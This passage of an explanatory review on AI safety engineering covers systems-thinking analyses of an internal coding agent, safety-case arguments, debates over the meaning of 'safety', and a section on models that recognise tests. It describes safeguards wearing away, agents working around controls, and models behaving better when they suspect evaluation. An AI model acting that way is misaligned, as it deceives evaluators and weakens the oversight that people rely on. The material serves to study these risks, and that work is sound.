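The prompts help people notice slow causes that unstructured discussion can easily skip, such as a supervisor's understanding of the system gradually going out of date. But the framework does not yet fully cover groups of AI agents, AI that improves itself, or systems with no single controller. The first gap is serious because companies already run agents in large teams.

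Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, compare three methods on one case, a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents:

| Method | Question | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| STECA, for early plans | Do the published rules describe a complete system of control? | They name someone who can expand an agent's use, but nobody who can restrict it |
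| STPA | How could a control fail to keep the system safe? | Staff decide correctly to stop the agent, but too late |
| FRAM, for everyday variation | Could controls that work as designed still wear away? | People relax several safeguards at once |

Tests of the model alone would reveal none of these. The last finding is perhaps the most useful, because no single person does anything unreasonable. Suppose that three independent checks each miss one bad change in ten:

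1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

The agent then starts to produce more code, reviewers have less time for each change, and someone turns off alerts that have never caught anything. If each check now misses two in ten bad changes, the system misses eight in 1,000, which is eight times as many as before, even though the staff have relaxed each check only a little. This estimate is also optimistic, because the same pressures affect all three checks, which may start to miss the same things.

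FRAM also highlighted the risk that upgrading to a new model changes the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring is still set up for the old one. Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they may end up confirming the agent's account of what it did, even when they have plenty of time.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A name missing from a public document may only mean that the company has not published it. They used a language model to suggest scenarios and did not confirm that any of these hazards occurs in a real company. FRAM also assumes that everyone in the system is doing their best, so it would not cover an agent deliberately working around its safeguards.

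### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case for a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, would claim that deploying it in a stated setting does not create unacceptable risk. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for this into four types. The last column gives an invented defeater for each:

| Argument | What the company argues | A reason for doubt |
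|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause a catastrophe | The testers did not get the best out of it |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it if it tried | Managers can override the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe, but will not | It may behave well only when it suspects a test |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | The advisers may share its faults |

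The simplest argument is that a model is unable to cause serious harm, but a company can't keep making it as its models improve. The company then has to rely more on safeguards that control the models, so the hazards that Mylius and Carlucci's group found matter for these safety cases. If safeguards are the main evidence, the safety case should account for a manager who can switch them off.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) provides reusable templates for safety cases. In older safety cases, engineers specify what a system will do and then show that it does so. Developers of AI models often discover what a model can do only after training it, and they may have no agreed right answers to test it against. The templates therefore include patterns for newly discovered abilities, models that keep changing, comparison with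 an existing system, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold.

Lee and colleagues apply their approach to a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders, which are companies' bids for public contracts. They distinguish five types of argument. For such a system, these might look as follows, again with invented examples:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Demonstrative | The system found the missing document in all 300 incomplete test bids |
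| Comparative | It agrees with human panels as often as they agree with each other |
| Causal | It never sees the bidders' names, so it cannot favour a famous one |
| Risk-based | A wrong score changes the winner in fewer than one tender in 1,000 |
| Normative | A losing bidder can get reasons and a review by a person, which is what fairness requires |

The comparative argument is attractive when nobody knows which bid was best, but it relies on human panels that nobody has ever certified. If two panels choose different winners in 12 out of 100 tenders, and the AI differs from a panel in 10, the department could say that the AI is no less consistent than people. But if the panels favoured large companies, an AI that copied them would too.

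The department may also depend on a model that an outside supplier can update without asking. After an update, the department's evidence would apply to a version it no longer uses. A template can include a reminder to repeat the tests after each update, but the department needs a contract to require the supplier to announce updates.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's four questions

Bloomfield and Rushby examined the safety frameworks in which AI companies and governments set out how they will manage dangerous models. They organise their criticism around four questions: what the system is, how good it has to be, how its criticality affects development, and how much people should trust it.

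The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft, engine or propeller, because the software's hazards depend on its surroundings. If a general-purpose model gave the wrong tightness for a bolt once in 1,000 answers, the error would lose someone a point in a quiz, but in a tool for aircraft mechanics it could contribute to a crash unless a second mechanic checked the bolt. The model is identical in both cases, and its developer may not know about either use.

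The developer of a general-purpose AI model can hardly start the normal safety process, because the model has no fixed use. The first five steps are to describe the system's environment, say what the system should do there, find the hazards, set safety requirements, and check that the requirements address the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications will have to do this work. They want model developers to help by working through representative uses in detail. A hospital or an airline could then build on those examples, though a hospital with an unusual use would still have to start almost from the beginning.

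The second question concerns how much risk is tolerable. The commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul focus on catastrophes that malicious people might cause. Bloomfield and Rushby would add ordinary errors, because a small risk grows when enough people meet it. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in ten million, and people hold a billion conversations with it a day, then:

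1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100 dangerous answers a day

Many users would ignore the advice or ask a doctor. But a developer that tested the model on a million conversations would most likely never see the problem.

They warn that a company cannot make an everyday product fit for critical use by working harder at the same methods, because critical systems need different ones, such as run-time assurance. The frameworks they examined mostly rely on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. The criticism is fair, but run-time assurance is harder to apply to general-purpose AI than to aircraft. A monitor can check an aircraft's height above the ground, but no simple program can check whether advice is sound when it could be about any subject.

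The last question has two parts: how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby think the usual tests of AI models, including attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, give very little confidence. They also want the strength of the evidence to depend on the decision it supports, especially on whether that decision can be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one it has published for anyone to download, so publishing should require stronger evidence.

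### Tests that a model can recognise

Engineers who test a hydraulic pump on the ground can reproduce the pressure, heat and vibration of a flight. The pump cannot detect that it is on a test rig, so it fails there about as often as it would in the air. Every calculation of an upper limit on the failure rate from failure-free trials depends on this similarity.

Volkswagen's diesel cars broke the rule because its engineers programmed them to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model can recognise tests without being programmed to, and the output of some recent models has included suspicions that they were being tested.

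Suppose that a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure. Normally, testers could be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. Now suppose that it suspected a test in 96% of them, and that suspicion makes it behave better. Only the other 4% are evidence about its ordinary behaviour:

3,000 × 4/100 = 120 tests

With 120 tests, the limit rises from one failure in 1,000 to one in 40. Running more tests of the same kind would be an inefficient way to lower it again, since 24 out of every 25 would not count.

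If a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, all 3,000 results are valid, but this is hard to establish. Testers can compare the cases in which a model mentions its suspicion with those in which it doesn't, though it may suspect a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests help, as does monitoring ordinary use, which is like measuring a car's exhaust on the road. However, monitoring provides evidence only after release, and a safety case has to justify the release.

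### Known risks that nobody acted on

Most of this research aims to find hazards that people have missed. But Kroll and colleagues argue in "Unsafe at any AUC" that many disasters, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, happened because social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting on risks that people already knew about. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and AUC is a common score for a model's performance.

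Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals in Challenger's boosters could fail in the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA came to accept warning signs as normal. Listing more hazards would not have helped much, because this one was already known. Kroll and colleagues see similar conditions in the technology industry, including constant time pressure, a dislike of bad news and rewards for new features over safety. They recommend senior safety posts, records of who is responsible for what, serious study of near misses, and incentives for "curmudgeons" who keep looking for problems.

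These proposals suit the hazards identified with STPA inside AI companies, where a manager might overrule the security staff. Kroll and colleagues nevertheless reject research on catastrophes from hypothetical future AI because they think it distracts from real systems. This objection is weaker against Carlucci's group, which studies coding agents that companies already use.

Kroll and colleagues also give an example of the risk in turning a social harm into an engineering quantity. An American healthcare model selected patients for extra help, using the cost of their past care to measure how ill they were. Black patients spent less than white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their measure concealed it.

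An analyst who writes "loss of diversity" in the first step of STPA also has to choose a measure for it, such as the share of generated pictures that show women. An ethicist whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed in 2022 said this kind of analysis involves "choosing proxies for social phenomena", and the proxies will be insufficient. Engineers can reduce the problem by asking the people affected whether a proxy measures what they care about, and changing it if it doesn't.

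The methods also assume that somebody will build the system. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that uses data about people to classify them by gender. STPA might make this software slightly safer, for instance by revealing that nobody can correct a mistake. But a company could fix every hazard STPA identifies without asking whether software should classify people by gender at all.

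## The dispute over how far the word safety should stretch, from 2023

Software that classifies people by gender may never injure anyone, so whether it is a safety problem depends on what "safety" means. This became a practical question in 2023, when Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit and founded an AI Safety Institute. Governments had to decide which risks such bodies would study, and researchers argued about whose work counted as AI safety research.

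### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam coined "concept creep" for the way words connected with harm come to cover more over time. For example, researchers in the 1970s used "bullying" for children who repeatedly and deliberately hurt someone weaker. They later applied it to milder behaviour, such as a single unintended slight, and to different behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague. Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened in both of these ways as AI has advanced.

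Their baseline is the engineering definition of safety, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. They chose it because international standards already use it, engineers broadly agree on it, and much AI safety research uses methods from safety engineering. The definition includes severe psychological injury such as trauma, so the dispute isn't simply about whether mental harm counts.

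Some argue that the word safety has stretched to cover new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, listed systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the matters relevant to safety, and the European Network for AI Safety describes the field as protecting humanity from uncontrollable AI. The word has also stretched to cover milder harms, such as low mood. Some researchers now want safety tests for chatbots to measure users' emotional wellbeing.

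These examples are good evidence that people use the word "safety" more widely, but weaker evidence about the harms. Fearnley and Habli cite a study by Qiu and colleagues as finding that mental state deteriorated in over 34.4% of participants who regularly talked to character-based chatbots, but those participants were users simulated by a language model.

Existential risk also fits the theory awkwardly. Human extinction would be death on a vast scale, so a superintelligent AI would mainly be a new cause of an old harm. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also includes humanity losing its agency, which is a better example of a new kind of harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were concerned with existential risk from the start. On that account, "creep"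 partly describes two traditions coming to share one name.

Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the wider meaning. Analysts may notice more harms and how they interact, and anyone writing a safety case has to specify which harms it covers. The drawbacks are quarrels between factions, an overloaded discipline and a word that may become too vague to use. Vagueness also makes "safetywashing" easier for companies, who can present a general improvement in a model as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli ask people to state which meaning they are using, but do not judge whether the change is progress overall.

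### Rival definitions

A few months before the summit, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued for a broad meaning of safety. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they called the prevailing technical research agenda inadequate and wanted researchers to study AI together with the society that uses it. They held that making AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government for an "expansive" definition of safety in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). In its advice on the summit, the institute grouped harms into accidents, malicious misuse, harms in the supply chain, and structural harms to society. It counted a self-driving car crash and discrimination in screening job applications as accidents.

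The governments at the summit signed a declaration that went a long way towards this. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) that it stretched safety to "Pretty much all values under the sun". He objected more to grouping all these values under one word than to caring about them, and he hoped the declaration's breadth meant that politicians had recognised that extinction was too narrow a focus. Brent Mittelstadt, also at Oxford, complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. Both could be right, since the declaration covered far more than the summit's main agenda.

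In a passage that Fearnley and Habli quote, the journalist Reed Albergotti argues against a broad meaning of safety by comparison with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The agency protects workers from physical harm, and Albergotti asks readers to imagine it also having to prevent discrimination and retrain people who lose their jobs. This is a good argument for dividing the work, but the United States has a separate agency for workplace discrimination. The comparison therefore supports a narrow meaning of safety only where another body has the power to deal with the other problems.

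Other researchers want to reconnect AI safety with engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched for research on safe, robust or aligned AI and selected 383 of the 2,783 papers they found. They sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as corrupted images that a model misclassifies. About two thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete remedy, and very few dealt explicitly with extinction, according to Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*.

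The method partly explains these results. A search for "robust" will find papers about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out most unpublished papers and the online forums where many people who worry about existential risk discuss it. The review shows that a large body of practical safety research exists, but not what most people who call themselves AI safety researchers care about.

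Kasirzadeh's practical argument is stronger. Lawmakers can regulate failures they can observe without agreeing on the probability of extinction, and people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree that driverless cars should obey speed limits. One objection is that remedies for today's AI may not work on a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh replies that aircraft inspection also developed gradually, as people learned from failures. This reply is less convincing, because people can only learn from failures they survive, which is why the engineers who built nuclear missiles had to give up "fly-fix-fly".

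In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and using AI systems. They reject limiting the field to future catastrophes because the same faults can cause large and small harms. For example, a language model may produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. They also reject limiting the field to engineering methods because that would exclude proposals to license powerful models and philosophical work on whether AI systems would seek power.

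They argue that a field organised their way would reduce harm most effectively because it would choose projects on merit. That is nearly true by definition if people can compare the merits, but a funder choosing between research on biased recruitment and research on biological weapons still has no common unit for comparing them. The definition also classifies research, not products, and includes no level of acceptable risk, so an engineer could not use it to decide whether a landing aid is safe.

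*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses "safety" in the narrow sense of system safety engineering and separates it from alignment, the effort to make AI pursue human goals and values. A system can do what its makers intended and still be dangerous, as when an aircraft's thrust reversers would not open on a wet runway.

Habli keeps the meaning of safety narrow, focused on physical and psychological harm, but places it beside fairness and autonomy in a wider ethics assurance argument, as one attribute of a trustworthy system. Habli still thinks it counterproductive to consider safety without fairness. In an earlier article in *AI Safety*, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked whether safety engineers could realistically take on intangible social and economic harms.

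### Three harms and four questions

The answer depends on the harm. Engineers can only assure a system against it if people can define it, measure it, trace it to a design choice and agree how much is acceptable:

| | Physical injury | Over-reliance on a chatbot | Unfair allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people define it? | Yes | Partly | They disagree |
| Can they measure it? | Yes, though rare injuries take a lot of data | Yes, in large trials | Yes, once they choose a definition |
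| Can they trace it to a design choice? | Usually | Across many users, but seldom for one person | Often |
| Is there an acceptable level? | Yes, in many industries | None agreed | For some measures, in some laws |
| Tools that still work | Fault trees, STPA, safety cases, run-time monitors | STPA, assurance cases, monitoring after release | STPA, traceable requirements, assurance cases, monitoring by group |

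Physical injury is the easiest kind of harm to include under "safety". Investigators can examine a crashed car and its software, and regulators can count injuries per mile. Assessment is less certain when a general-purpose model gives dangerous medical advice, because its developer may never learn what the user did next, but everyone agrees that a poisoning caused by that advice would be a harm.

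**Over-reliance on a chatbot** is a behaviour, so analysts first have to specify the harm it leads to. A user may put off seeing a doctor, which could be fatal, or may become lonelier or more depressed. Psychologists have questionnaires for measuring depression, but Fearnley and Habli note that laws and regulations do not define psychological harm.

Causation is also hard to establish, because lonely people may be more likely to use chatbots in the first place. A randomised trial would deal with this problem. Suppose that over six months depression gets markedly worse in 10% of people without the chatbot and 12% of people with it. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 50 million similar people used the chatbot, the number who got worse because of it would be:

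50,000,000 × 2/100 = 1,000,000

Nobody could say which million users were harmed, because 10 out of every 12 who got worse would have done so anyway, so an accident investigation would be of little use. But the company could randomly give half its users a version that suggests ending long conversations, and compare the two halves. This would give better evidence about a design choice than aircraft makers can usually get, though the other half would be using a version the company suspects is harmful.

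STPA would still help, for example by leading analysts to ask what happens if the chatbot keeps a suicidal user talking instead of directing them to help. A monitor could look for signs of such a crisis but would probably miss a slow decline. A fault tree would be little use because a user's mood has no component failure rates to combine. Setting an acceptable level of harm is harder still, since the chatbot may also make some users feel less lonely. Drug regulators weigh side effects against benefits for patients with a particular illness, and this approach could work for a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression. It is much less clear how to apply it to a chatbot that people use for everything.

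**Unfair allocation** is easy to measure in several incompatible ways. Suppose that software shortlists job applicants from two groups of 1,000. In group A 500 people are suitable for the job, and in group B 200 are. The software picks 80% of the suitable applicants and, by mistake, 10% of the others:

Group A: 500 × 80/100 + 500 × 10/100 = 450 shortlisted, of whom 400 are suitable

Group B: 200 × 80/100 + 800 × 10/100 = 240 shortlisted, of whom 160 are suitable

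The company could call this fair because a suitable applicant has the same chance of being shortlisted in either group. An applicant from group B could call it unfair because the software shortlists 45% of group A and only 24% of group B. An employer might also notice that 89% of the shortlisted people in group A are suitable but only 67% in group B, and come to distrust group B. As long as the groups have different shares of suitable applicants, no software that is better than chance but imperfect can equalise all these figures. Calling applicants "suitable" may also hide unfairness, for example if group B had worse schools.

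Under American employment guidelines from 1978, a selection rate for one group that is below four fifths of the highest group's is a warning sign. Here the ratio is 24/45, or about 53%, so the software fails this test. An acceptable level can therefore exist, but only for whichever definition the authorities have chosen. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write in a footnote that AI safety research usually takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that people can measure it. Work that challenges those assumptions, as much of the argument about fairness does, often falls outside the field even as broadly as they define it.

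Allocation also differs from injury because helping one group can mean taking from another. Better brakes can make everyone on the road safer, but if the employer can interview only 690 people, every extra place for group B comes from group A. Engineers can't simply keep adding precautions until the next one costs too much, because a precaution that helps one applicant can take an interview from another. They can still trace a fairness requirement to the code, test each group separately and record the reason for choosing the requirement.

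### Who decides what is acceptable

Engineers should not decide alone how much unfairness to accept, but AI developers currently make many comparable decisions about their own models. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) examines the frameworks in which companies specify which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards they would then add. Meta, for instance, commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta judges what is acceptable. California now requires large developers to publish and follow such frameworks, which makes the limits more binding, but the companies still set them.

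Singhal considers this closer to security than to safety, because the developer checks whether a model stays inside a boundary that the developer drew. The criticism is fair. Society did not choose aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours very democratically either, but public officials set it, applied it to every manufacturer, and could refuse to certify an aircraft.

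Which harms a framework covers matters as much as the limits it sets. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) notes that most developers' frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA's is an exception, since it refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee. Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

Governments can also change the list quickly. According to The Independent, Britain's AI Safety Institute began in 2023 with a remit that ranged from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the government said it would "not focus on bias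 or freedom of speech".

Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned". Discrimination law still applied after the announcement, but people who had relied on the word "safety" to keep bias on the institute's agenda had little protection when a minister chose a different word.

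Tasioulas wants "serious democratic participation" in turning values into rules. An article in The Conversation raised a related concern, that the summit's "safety" theme could present regulation as technical problems for experts in industry and government. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, criticised building policy around "safe AI" even after Kamala Harris, then US vice president, had defined the term to cover threats to individuals and communities. By August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute had made who decides what "safe AI" means one of its five tests for a British AI bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

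Participation would help most with questions that can't be settled by measurement, such as which kind of fairness a recruiter should aim for. But a majority might accept a harm that falls mostly on a minority, so a vote can't replace legal rights. The people harmed may also live in a different country from those who vote.

### Hidden hazards and diluted attention

*The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of this last problem. For the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, the team reviewed 333 sources on AI in engineered systems and found that safety improvements often came with new harms, frequently to different people. Labelled pictures help cameras recognise factory hazards, for example, but some data labellers in Kenya earned as little as $5.42 for a day of up to 12 hours.

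Industrial robots prevent injuries by taking over dangerous and repetitive work. But Coldicutt and colleagues cite studies linking the robots to more depression and anxiety among Chinese workers, and to more deaths from drugs and alcohol in the United States. In Germany, new jobs and retraining seem to have reduced the effect for some workers. These studies compare whole populations, so they can't show that a particular robot harmed a particular person.

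The environmental examples include a data centre in Mansfield, Georgia, that increased water use by 200 million gallons a year, and a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, powered by 33 methane gas turbines. Campaigners estimated that the turbines had increased the city's smog by 30 to 60%. The review used news reports and campaigners' figures as well as academic research, and its literature search lasted only 20 days, so it is better at finding possible harms than at establishing their size.

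Most of these harms do not require a new definition of safety, because the existing one already covers damage to health from smog, damage to the environment from polluted water, and deaths from alcohol. A conventional analysis misses them because it stops at the factory or the aircraft and leaves out the power station and the people who labelled the data. Engineers could include them by widening the boundary of the system. Low pay, however, is a safety problem only under a broader definition or when it leads to illness or injury.

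Coldicutt and colleagues conclude that the power to decide which outcomes matter more lies outside traditional assurance frameworks. A safety engineer at the factory could record that a camera depends on badly paid labelling, but couldn't raise the labellers' wages in Kenya. The factory's managers could make decent pay a condition of the contract if they can find out who did the work.

Silva's study examined what a narrow safety field leaves out, using language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, but only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. This low figure is partly a result of the study's definitions. Each paper went into a single category, and discrimination was defined as a subject for AI ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally have counted as ethics. The figure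 still suggests that few researchers studying misuse and loss of control also consider whether these would affect some groups more than others.

No comparable study shows that a wide definition of safety has drawn attention away from lethal hazards, but the danger is plausible. Haddon-Cave found that some military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as deadly ones, even though those cases covered only traditional harms. A team with 200 hours could spend an average of 10 hours on each of 20 hazards, but only two and a half on each of 80. It could preserve its focus on lethal hazards by giving them their own list, reviewers and limits, so that an improvement in users' mood could never offset a higher chance of a crash.

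Separate lists would still have to be open to correction, because a social harm can become lethal. False accusations of benefits fraud would probably go on the fairness list, yet such accusations in the Netherlands led some people to kill themselves.
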